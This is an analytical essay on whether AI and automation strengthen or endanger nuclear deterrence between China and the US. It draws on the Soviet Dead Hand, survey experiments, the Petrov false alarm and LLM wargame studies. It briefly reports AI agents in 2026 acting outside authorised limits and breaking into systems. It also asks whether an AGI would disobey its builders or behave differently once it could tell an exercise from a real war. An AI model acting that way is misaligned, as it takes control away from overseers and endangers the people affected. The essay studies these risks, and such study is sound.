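Nobody knows what the real chance of a false launch would be. RAND noted in a study of nuclear misinterpretation that the United States didn't appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, even with people in charge. The risk probably also varies from year to year, because mistakes are more likely in a crisis. Kahn found that most people preferred an accident-proof system that a clever enemy might defeat to an invulnerable system with a 1 percent risk of accidental war.

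The defender could also solve its problem without a machine. It only needs to raise the attacker's estimate from 5 percent to something above 10, and deeper bunkers, extra radio links or deputies with authority to fire might be enough. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Delegation carries the risk that an officer will fire without good reason. China may need such a remedy more than most countries. Its base commanders have to wait for an order from the Central Military Commission, so an enemy might hope to prevent a launch by destroying the commission or cutting its communications.

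### The Soviet Dead Hand

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for retaliation, called Dead Hand. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them and destroy most of their missiles before launch, and that the missile defences Ronald Reagan had proposed would then stop the rest. According to SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), this fear led to Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union brought online in 1985. Many writers call the whole system Perimeter, but SIPRI uses that name only for the rockets that would have broadcast the launch orders. SIPRI also warns that accounts of how the system worked differ.

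In the usual account, Soviet leaders who feared an attack would first send a preliminary command that prepared the nuclear forces to accept a launch order. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they found any, the system would check whether its communication links to the leadership still worked. If the links had failed, it would pass launch authority to a small group of duty officers deep inside a protected bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would send orders to silos, submarines and bombers. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the missiles could launch even if the crews at their silos were dead.

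So a leader still had to turn the system on, and an officer still had to launch the rockets. It is less clear how much of a safeguard the officers were. SIPRI quotes the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of Dead Hand, as suggesting that they might be "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system". If their superiors had given permission and every item on the checklist was satisfied, they would probably have done what they were trained to do. But a Soviet watch officer in 1983 refused to believe his own early-warning system, so an officer might not have followed his training.

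The Soviet Union never told the United States about Dead Hand, which is strange because a machine can't deter an adversary that doesn't know it exists.

But the system may have been designed to restrain the Soviets themselves. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a magazine report in which Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, two Russians familiar with the system, said this was its purpose. A Soviet leader who saw a warning on a screen could turn the system on and wait to see whether any bombs landed, instead of having to choose between launching at once and possibly never launching at all.

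Automation is easier to justify as an alternative to launching on warning than as a way to frighten the enemy. If China's leaders fear that a first strike would kill them, a system that waits for explosions would be safer than launching on warning, because it would launch by mistake only if several kinds of sensor were wrong at the same time and the links to Beijing had also failed. But leaders would have to trust the system enough to hold fire during what looked like an attack, and there is no public evidence that any Soviet leader ever did.

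Automation also can't protect the missiles. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had helped run Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter still functioned and had been improved. But by the time it activated, he said, there would be little left to launch, as Warrior Maven reports in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. Even a guaranteed order to fire is a weak threat if it reaches only a few missiles and the enemy has good defences.

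The United States had its own rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but it never built them into anything like Dead Hand because it feared an accident, according to SIPRI.

### Should America build one?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their reasoning, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike, so an enemy might cripple American command and communications before anyone could order retaliation. An automated system would help ensure that the United States still retaliated.

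Automation does help in this case from the worked example, so the proposal is more reasonable than it sounds. But the argument confuses having too little time to decide with having nobody left to decide. A system meant to retaliate after every leader is dead can wait for bombs to explode, but one meant to make up for slow leaders has to act while the missiles are still in the air, when a false warning can start a war.

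Even people who favor using AI in nuclear systems have mostly rejected letting a machine carry out retaliation. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whose work Zhang and Du used to argue that AI strengthens deterrence, wrote that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making". They want accountable people to make the moral choice, an objection that would apply even if the machine worked perfectly.

Other critics doubt that it would work, partly for the reasons Ding and Jiang gave: scarce training data and biased developers. The Soviet Union had trouble with bias in VRYAN, a computer program meant to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selective data that fitted what they already believed about American aggression, and its biased assessments contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

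An enemy might also hack the system, and disconnecting it from the internet wouldn't make it safe. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack damaged an Iranian nuclear facility that wasn't connected to the internet. In wargames run by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues with officers, officials and academics from around the world, many players who could exploit a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. If an enemy thinks it can switch off a dead hand, having one may be worse than having none, because its owner will have spent less on keeping people alive to order retaliation.

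The Pentagon doesn't seem to be in a hurry to bring AI into nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that this is "clearly taking a back seat" to using AI in planning, intelligence and office work. Some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

### Do automated threats frighten people?

Since no country has publicly threatened anyone with an automated nuclear system, Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory with surveys in Britain. They asked people to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Everyone first read a version with a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, then one in which Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere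 in Europe if NATO ignores the warning. Half read that Putin would decide whether to launch, and the other half read that Russian AI would launch automatically if it detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

In the first survey, of 800 members of the public in September 2023, respondents found the automated threat clearly more credible. People given the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon about 12 percentage points higher than people told that Putin would decide. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. They also put the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher.

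A second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put all three versions to 117 members of Parliament, using the milder wording.

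| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, not automated | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought Russia was about equally likely to fire whether or not the threat was automated, and their estimates of accident risk didn't differ significantly either. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less confident in their estimates about a new technology that nobody can bargain with. Or the MPs may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

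The experiments show that automation can make a threat more credible even in unfavourable conditions. Putin was threatening to use nuclear weapons first, against nuclear-armed countries, to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Russia itself would be far easier to believe, so automation would add less credibility. The nearest Chinese equivalent to Putin's threat would be a threat to use nuclear weapons if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan. An automated version of that threat would break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

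The respondents also had an advantage over real governments, because they read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and that the automated system was on. In a real crisis, those agencies would have to find out whether the system existed, whether it worked and whether Putin had kept a way to turn it off.

### Would an AGI obey?

SIPRI compares Dead Hand to an automated telephone exchange because it followed simple rules and had no intelligence. This strengthened the commitment to retaliate, because a device of this kind follows its rules even when retaliation is pointless.

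An AGI could reconsider whether to retaliate, which is the problem automation was supposed to solve. Suppose its builders tell it to protect the country and the country is then destroyed. It might conclude, like Kahn's president, that launching now would protect no one, and it might lack the anger that could drive the president to launch anyway. The builders could train it to retaliate regardless, but then they would not be using its judgment for that decision, and a much simpler machine would be enough.

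An AGI might be more useful for working out whether an attack had really happened, while a person or a fixed rule determined what came next. The enemy could then target the AGI by trying to convince it that the explosions were an accident, or by forging a message from the dead leaders telling it to wait. A third country that wanted a war between the other two could fake an attack.

An AGI might also pursue goals that its owners never chose. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly acted outside their authorised limits, and some broke into computer systems. None of them controlled weapons, but their behaviour is a reason to doubt that written orders alone would constrain an AGI.

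A threat could still deter even if the AGI carrying it out were likely to disobey. In the worked example, the attacker holds back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10 percent, so an AGI with only a 30 percent chance of firing after the leaders' deaths would still deter it. The AGI would have to be much more reliable when nobody has attacked, since even a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a false launch was a serious risk. Doubts about an AGI's obedience are therefore a strong reason not to put one in charge, but they do little to show that an enemy wouldn't fear it.

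The enemy does need some idea of what the machine will do. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade by autonomous weapons set to attack anything that comes within a certain distance. Deterrence is most stable when the weapons reliably do this and the other side knows it. If the weapons are unpredictable and the defender hasn't communicated what they can do, neither side knows what will happen when a ship comes within that distance. Sacks recommends testing such weapons openly, even if this reveals some secrets.

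That advice suits a weapon with one simple rule. An AGI free to judge for itself would be harder to demonstrate, because good behaviour in a hundred exercises wouldn't show what it would do in a real war, especially if it could tell an exercise from a war. A country could make its AGI more predictable by taking away that freedom, but this would make it more like the telephone exchange.

### Battlefield speed and nuclear retaliation

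The case for letting machines fire is much stronger on a conventional battlefield. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that any military that insists on keeping people in the loop will lose. He says the same of keeping people "on the loop", where they supervise and step in only when necessary. He imagines thousands of drone swarms fighting at once, each with thousands of drones. If a swarm of 10,000 loses 1,000 while attacking the first of its ten targets, software agents immediately redirect some of the other 9,000. The battle would have moved on before a human commander could approve the change. People would do their work before the war, by writing out the commander's intent in what might be tens of thousands of pages.

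This scenario is hypothetical, and Lacey concedes that AGI systems might be brittle and collapse when they met something outside their training data. But the basic point about drones is plausible. If a country's drones had to wait for permission to fire, an invader might have a better chance of winning and would be harder to deter. This is also the best case for Rong and Hu's argument, since they were writing about intelligent weapons in general.

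The argument mostly fails for nuclear retaliation. In a drone battle, the slower side may lose the forces it needs to keep fighting. But a submarine that has survived a first strike can destroy the same city an hour or a week later, and the attacker knows this in advance. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that a country whose forces can survive an attack can respond with care and control, and is better able to deal with false alarms. The defender needs its weapons, and someone with authority to use them, to survive.

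Speed matters more if the weapons would be destroyed on the ground. A country that relied on missiles in vulnerable silos, and planned to launch them on warning, would have only minutes to act. Lacey's reasoning starts to apply there, though moving the missiles into tunnels or out to sea would remove the problem without automating anything. China has mobile launchers and submarines as well as silos, so it doesn't have to launch before an attack lands.

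Lacey doesn't want machines to start a war between AGI-enabled militaries. He says humans must keep making this decision because false alerts have brought the world close to nuclear war before. But he also wants military systems to be ready to defend themselves without authorisation if an enemy attacks first. If a machine decides whether the enemy has attacked first, it is making a large part of the decision to go to war.

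The conflict in his scenario could also turn nuclear. In the first seconds, AI agents would attack "the full spectrum of enemy systems", which might include radars and communications also needed for nuclear retaliation. The enemy's leaders could then reasonably fear that someone was trying to cut them off from their missiles, the same fear that led the Soviet Union to build Dead Hand.

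## Does machine speed leave less time for bargaining?

Faster machines leave less time for bargaining when leaders think they must act at once or lose their weapons. Leaders who can wait may gain time, because good software helps them understand the situation sooner. Rong and Hu's claim that AGI's speed compresses the room for strategic manoeuvre therefore holds only for some arsenals. China's new silos and warning satellites are moving it closer to the first situation, in which leaders feel they must act at once.

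### Where the minutes go

A country that wants to fire back before an incoming missile lands has only a few minutes, and any bargaining has to happen in that time. In the same minutes, its sensors must detect the launch, its officers must assess whether the warning is real, a leader must decide what to do, and an order must go to the launch crews or a message to the enemy.

Outsiders don't know how long most of these steps take in China, but the Pentagon has published estimates for the first. According to *The Pentagon’s New China Report* (Erickson, 2025), Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile about 90 seconds after launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. A missile from the American mainland takes roughly half an hour to arrive. If officers need six minutes to assess the warning, and the launch order has to go out five minutes before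 impact for China's missiles to get away, a four-minute alert leaves the leaders 15 minutes. The six-minute and five-minute figures are illustrative, as are the shorter flight and the faster assessment in the table.

| Time left for leaders to decide | Assessment takes 6 minutes | Software cuts assessment to 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute flight, from the American mainland | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
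| 12-minute flight, from a nearby submarine | None (3 minutes short) | 2 minutes |

AI doesn't make missiles fly faster, so in this calculation better software can only help the side under attack. The danger is that an enemy's AI might find and hit weapons so quickly that the country that owns them feels it has to fire early, or that leaders might let a machine decide as well as assess because it is so quick. A country with a second-strike capability doesn't face this deadline.

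Leaders use spare time to check a warning against other sensors, to ask the other government what it is doing, and to calm down. When John F. Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, he and many of his advisers first leaned towards an air strike, but after nearly a week of argument he chose a naval blockade. A faster computer couldn't have done the thinking for them, but it might have spotted the missiles earlier and given them another week to decide.

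### When two machines react to each other

Machine speed could cause more trouble with cyberattacks than with missiles, because cyberattacks have no half-hour flight time. Jiang Tianjiao, who wrote with Ding Yi about the dangers of American military AI, describes one way this might happen in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on a network. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that the country under attack might struggle to tell whether the attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction. If the target were a nuclear command network, the country's leaders could have only minutes to decide.

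If two such systems each answered the other with an attack 20 percent bigger than the last, and each reply took two seconds, they would exchange 30 replies in a minute. The last would be about 237 times the size of the original intrusion (1.2³⁰). Two governments trading one reply a day would take a month to reach that point, and could stop on any day before then. If each reply were instead 20 percent smaller than the last, the attacks would shrink until the exchange ended, and fast machines would get there sooner. The escalation therefore comes from the rules the programmers chose, but speed leaves people less chance to notice it and step in.

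Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down about 9 percent, much of it within minutes, before the index recovered most of the loss that afternoon. A five-second automatic halt on a Chicago futures exchange helped stop the slide. The exchange could impose that pause on everyone who traded there, but no authority can do so for China and the United States, so each would have to build a pause into its own systems and trust the other to do the same.

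Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, so that either government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two militaries already have a crisis line, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days or longer (AsiaOne).

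So China's bureaucracy may be the slowest part of bargaining with Beijing. If a cyber exchange lasted a minute, the Americans could still be waiting for an explanation long after it ended, and might take the silence as a sign of guilt. China could reduce this danger by approving a holding message in advance, which a duty officer could send without asking anyone. The message need only state that China is investigating and has not ordered an attack, but it would not help unless Washington believed it.

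### The 90-second estimate

Chinese military researchers are more worried about American speed than about their own. Chris Buckley of *The New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies for an article published in November 2026. According to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), Buckley found researchers warning that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences estimated that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. That estimate is unrelated to the 90 seconds that China's satellites need to detect a launch.

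It isn't obvious why a faster American decision should frighten China, since a country that strikes first picks the moment and can take months to decide. Speed matters mainly against targets that move. Suppose a satellite spots a mobile launcher leaving its tunnel and driving away at 60 kilometres an hour. If the Americans take 30 minutes to decide and their missile takes another 30 to arrive, the launcher could be 60 kilometres away by then. If they decide in 90 seconds, it could still be more than 31 kilometres away, far enough to survive. To hit it, the Americans would also have to track it and redirect the missile in flight, or fire from much closer.

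Faster decisions would therefore be dangerous when combined with better tracking, and the Chinese researchers fear both. China also has far fewer warheads than the United States, which has about 1,800 deployed, so losing warheads in a first strike would hurt it more. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the *Times* that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, says the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry (Stanciuc).

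The estimate may be about responding to an incoming attack rather than launching a first strike, since fifteen to thirty minutes is roughly the warning an American president might have. If AI could assess the attack in 90 seconds, the president could spend the rest of that time thinking or telephoning. The estimate is much more alarming if the president also has to decide within those 90 seconds.

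Some evidence suggests that Chinese experts overrate American military AI. CSET examined 58 articles by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics, published between 2016 and 2020. The writers most often argued that AI could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate. Some feared that China would have less time to respond to an imminent attack, and blamed American systems such as a long-range anti-ship missile and decision-support software. CSET found that the writers tended to describe American military AI as more capable than public reporting supported, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections.

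CSET couldn't compare the articles with secret American programmes, and AI has improved a lot since 2020, so some of the fears may have become more accurate. But Scharre and Depp found that nuclear operations are a low priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which suggests that the fears are still partly exaggerated.

CSET compares the Chinese discussions to American fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s, when many in Washington wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The fear helped justify a large American buildup. Likewise, China could shorten its own reaction time in response to an American capability that doesn't exist.

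The studies do not necessarily reflect Chinese policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* responded to an earlier *Times* article that used dozens of PLA studies to suggest a possible major shift in China's nuclear doctrine. It went through the sources and found little evidence of one. The later review is better evidence of what researchers fear than of what the Central Military Commission has decided.

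### China's own reaction time

China has nevertheless said openly that it wants to react faster. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government listed early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the areas it was improving. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that the government also blamed the United States for strengthening its "war-fighting capabilities" and deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and attack. The white paper does not go as far as confirming American intelligence claims about a more responsive force, according to the association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*. CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026), by researchers at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also describes a growing interest in early warning counterstrike.

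The PLA has also practised launching quickly. In December 2024 it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the Pentagon takes as a sign that the PLA could fire many silo-based missiles rapidly (Erickson). Kristensen and colleagues describe an exercise in November 2021 in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual drill was to evacuate, but the commander had his troops launch on the spot. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the battalion's role was nuclear or conventional.

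For a nuclear launch on warning, someone would have to reach Xi Jinping, possibly in the middle of the night, explain what the satellites had detected and get an order to the silos, all within about 15 minutes, as in the first example. China's usual practice of consulting for days before speaking to Washington would be too slow, as would any AI that needed a long conversation with Xi to explain its reasoning.

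But China doesn't have to follow this timetable. It keeps most of its warheads in storage, so in peacetime it couldn't fire many nuclear missiles however early the warning came. Kristensen and colleagues expect a nuclear attack to follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to install the warheads. Like Jia and Wang, they think some launchers hidden in mountain tunnels would survive. If so, China could let its silos be hit and retaliate later.

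The United States and Russia both keep silo-based missiles that they can launch on warning. Both insist that this is stabilising because an enemy has less reason to strike missiles that may be gone by the time its warheads arrive. This argument holds only if the warning is reliable. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal might make Chinese leaders less likely to overreact, because they would worry less about losing their weapons.

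### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known case of a person pausing over a nuclear warning came just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. US-Soviet relations were terrible because the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he reported it as a false alarm.

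Petrov later said that he hadn't been sure the alarm was false. But he doubted that the Americans would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted a system that was still new, and ground radar showed nothing. The alarm was indeed false, caused by the satellites detecting sunlight reflected off high clouds.

Petrov's case shows that a warning system can report an attack with high confidence when none has happened, and that an officer can disbelieve it under great pressure. It doesn't prove that he prevented a nuclear war, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had passed the warning on as genuine. We also can't infer from one case how often officers would do the same, and Petrov himself thought that some of his colleagues would have reported an attack. Historians have no case of an officer dismissing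 a warning that turned out to be real, because nobody has launched such an attack.

Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would have failed four years earlier, in November 1979, when American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. An officer who judged warnings by the size of the attack would have believed this one. American officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In both cases, people had another source of information and enough time to look at it.

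Software could make that comparison too, and a programmer could add a rule that a first strike is unlikely to involve only five missiles. Petrov did something harder by thinking of the rule himself, in a situation nobody had prepared him for. An ordinary program might not do that, but an AGI should be able to. More time also doesn't guarantee good judgment. Soviet forces had about two hours to identify the Korean airliner and still shot it down, killing 269 people.

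### How faster analysis could help

Based on the times in the table, machine speed could leave more time for bargaining. If software assesses a warning in one minute instead of six, leaders have five more minutes to call the other side. China Brief reports that Chinese experts worry about commanders being overwhelmed by information about what an enemy is doing. Software that sorts this information quickly could let a leader start with the important question instead of many minor ones.

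It could also reduce false alarms by comparing data from satellites, radars and other sensors as the data comes in. Suppose a system catches every real attack but gives a false alarm one day in 10,000. In peacetime, when the chance of an attack might be one in a million each day, a million days would bring about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an officer who hears the alarm should be about 99 percent sure that it is false. In a severe crisis, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack each day, a million days would bring about 100 false alarms and 1,000 real ones, so the officer should be about 91 percent sure that the alarm is real.

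If AI made false alarms 100 times rarer, there would be only one in those million days, which would plainly be an improvement. But even in peacetime, an alarm would then have a 50% chance of being real, so people would take it more seriously. Petrov could doubt his satellites partly because they were unproven. A remaining false alarm would be more dangerous than the ones officers had learned to ignore.

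AI might also help stabilise a crisis before any alarm sounds. Zhang and Du hoped it would help a government notice preparations for an attack, but it could also look for signs that the other side is not preparing one, such as warheads still in their depots. It could study how the other side might interpret a planned troop movement, then call the movement off. These uses are the strongest reply to Rong and Hu because they give leaders more options while they can still use them. An AGI would presumably do this better than today's systems.

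An enemy would try to corrupt the analysis, though. Chinese experts have suggested that someone could leak fake video or audio of a country's leaders to another country's intelligence services, or choose what to reveal and hide based on how an AI model weighs information (China Brief). Leaders would then have more time to consider false information. They might still notice the deception if they used the extra minutes to ask where the information came from before acting on it.

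### When analysis turns into decision

Yuan reports that Chinese writers list shorter decision times both among the benefits of AI for the PLA, because they allow faster responses, and among the ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear use. Both can be true because speed is more useful in a drone battle than in a nuclear crisis. But it will be hard to train officers to use the time saved to attack in battle and to reflect in a nuclear crisis, especially if the battle leads to the crisis.

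Analysis can largely determine a decision when it gives a leader a list of options. Chinese scholars expect generative AI to give commanders options for responding to nuclear and non-nuclear threats, according to China Brief. A leader with two minutes left would probably choose from the list and might not think of waiting if it wasn't included, so whoever or whatever wrote the list would have made much of the decision.

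It can also happen through automation bias, the uncritical trust in machines that Ding and Jiang warned about. Something close to this happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst at a U.S. special operations command used a chatbot to assess a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.

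*AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) reports that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials discovered the error. The account comes from four sources who spoke to CNN, and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. One source said that the intelligence report had "almost started a war". In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the episode could have led to human extinction. That seems exaggerated, since a boarding would have been a long way from a nuclear exchange.

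People were involved throughout. An analyst asked the question, officers read the report, and a boarding party stood ready to carry out the order. But the standard format made the chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence, and the operation was going ahead unless someone objected. A machine's advice is close to a decision when it takes effect unless someone intervenes. CNN's sources warned that pressure to produce intelligence faster could make analysts more likely to accept AI's conclusions without enough checking (Geo News).

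American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it reported that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The two governments argued for weeks while the ship waited at sea, then agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, where inspectors found no such chemicals. China was furious, but the weeks of argument had given both sides time to find a solution without an armed boarding. The 2026 error could also have happened without AI, but AI made it easy for one analyst to turn a bad guess into a polished report.

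People also deferred to equipment before chatbots existed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen. It reports an "expectation and false belief" that a data link and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working properly, although the link had been down for about three hours that evening.

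The number of targets also makes checking harder. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, more than one every minute and a half, and software generated hundreds of the coordinates. CNN's sources said out-of-date intelligence had led the military to target a school, and it isn't clear whether anyone checked (Air Force Times). Shanahan, who has long predicted a central role for AI in any war between the United States and China, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it (The Decoder, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*).

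A nuclear warning would get far more attention from senior officers than one target among a thousand, and most of them would know that such systems had been wrong before. But they would have only minutes to judge it, and none of them would have seen a real attack to compare it with. If the software had been right in every exercise, an officer would need courage to tell Xi Jinping to ignore the warning while China's missiles were still in their silos.

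## Do machines lack the empathy and flexibility that deterrence needs?

Today's language models can often predict what an opponent is likely to do, but they are bad at backing down in simulated nuclear crises. Training has made some of them reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This reluctance restrains them in part as concern for victims restrains people, though a deadline can weaken it. Rong and Hu's complaint that AGI lacks empathy is therefore partly right about current systems. Morris and Gao's summary added the charge of "rigid decision-making", which is mostly wrong because the models change their answers too easily.

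### Two kinds of empathy

Empathy can mean understanding what other people fear and want, or caring what happens to them. A person can have the first without the second, as a con artist might. Rong and Hu don't say which an AGI would lack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) touch on both in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, where they write that leaders in a crisis often have to see the situation as their opponents do and understand the harm war does beyond material losses.

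Understanding matters because a threat works through the opponent's estimates, not the defender's. In the island example, the attacker wanted something worth 10 points and saw a one-in-twenty chance of losing 100, so its expected loss of 5 didn't stop it. Suppose the defender realises that the attacker's leader mainly needs a success to show the public. It offers a fishing agreement worth 6 points to him, which he would forfeit by attacking. War now gains him only 4 points more than peace, and the same weak threat is enough. The condition for deterrence becomes

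p × C > G − S

where S is what the opponent gets by holding back. A defender that doesn't know what the opponent wants can't find a cheap S, and has to rely on a bigger or more believable threat.

The Cuban missile crisis ended with a bargain of this sort. By 27 October 1962, Kennedy had two messages from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In a private letter, Khrushchev had offered to withdraw the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. In a later public message, he also demanded that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey. Kennedy doubted that the first offer was still open. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally, thought it was, because Khrushchev needed to be able to tell his own side that he had saved Cuba.

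Kennedy offered the promise not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day. He also had good reason to be afraid, since the United States had far more nuclear weapons and was preparing an invasion. But a threat that gave him no way out would have forced him to choose between humiliation and war, and nobody knows which he would have chosen.

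Thompson was predicting what a man he had studied would do, and a machine could in principle do the same. Petrov made a similar judgment when he doubted that the Americans would attack with only five missiles, although Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits his "basic human essence and character".

Caring about the people who would die has a more mixed effect. Leaders who care about their own people are easier to deter, because an enemy can threaten something they value. A machine that gave no weight to deaths in its own country would be like the gambler in the PLA's 2020 textbook, who ignores losses and whom threats can't deter. Caring about the enemy's people makes a leader's threats less believable, since the enemy may doubt that the leader would kill millions. It also makes the leader slower to launch in response to a doubtful warning.

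Near the end of the crisis, Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear first strike if the Americans invaded Cuba. Khrushchev replied that this would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned first. Castro presumably understood the consequences too, but the two men gave them different weight.

### People misread each other too

Thompson's insight was unusual. Less than a month before a U.S. spy plane photographed the missiles in Cuba, American intelligence had judged that Moscow was unlikely to put them there. Khrushchev had expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place, a gamble that nearly went very wrong.

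Human officials have misread a Chinese threat before. In October 1950, Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Officials in Washington thought this was a bluff, partly because they distrusted the ambassador. Within weeks, Chinese and American soldiers were fighting each other.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that errors like these follow a pattern. Leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe. They know their own preparations are defensive and assume the other side knows it too, so when the other side arms in response, they see proof of hostility. Two governments that both want peace can frighten each other into a war this way.

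Blainey, the historian whom Rong and Hu cite, noticed that just before a war began, leaders on both sides often expected to win quickly, so at least one side was wrong. If Blainey was right that wars start from such mistakes, the "human nature" that Rong and Hu find missing in machines is also one of the main reasons deterrence fails. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would reduce miscalculation, but they don't count this in the machine's favour when they discuss deterrence.

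People's concern for others isn't reliable either. In what psychologists call "psychic numbing", concern for each victim fades as the number of victims grows, so a million deaths don't feel ten times as bad as 100,000. A machine could give the millionth death as much weight as the first, if its builders designed it to. But leaders can more easily ignore a casualty estimate when it is one of forty figures on a screen, and Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could help to start a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots and flooding leaders with information.

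So the fair comparison is between machines and actual leaders, who are often angry, tired or wrong. Experiments with language models provide some evidence, though few include human participants.

### The experiment PLA Daily cited

The study that Rong and Hu credited to Cornell, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest because its models are so old. Each of five language models in turn played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each country had a colour for a name, a short history and some goals. Every day it could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The prompts didn't reveal that the world was simulated.

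The researchers gave each action an escalation score, from −2 for a peaceful move such as disarmament to 28 for conventional violence and 60 for nuclear use, so it took 30 peaceful moves to cancel out one nuclear strike. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. One began with an invasion and another with a cyberattack. The third, "neutral" scenario is the one in PLA Daily.

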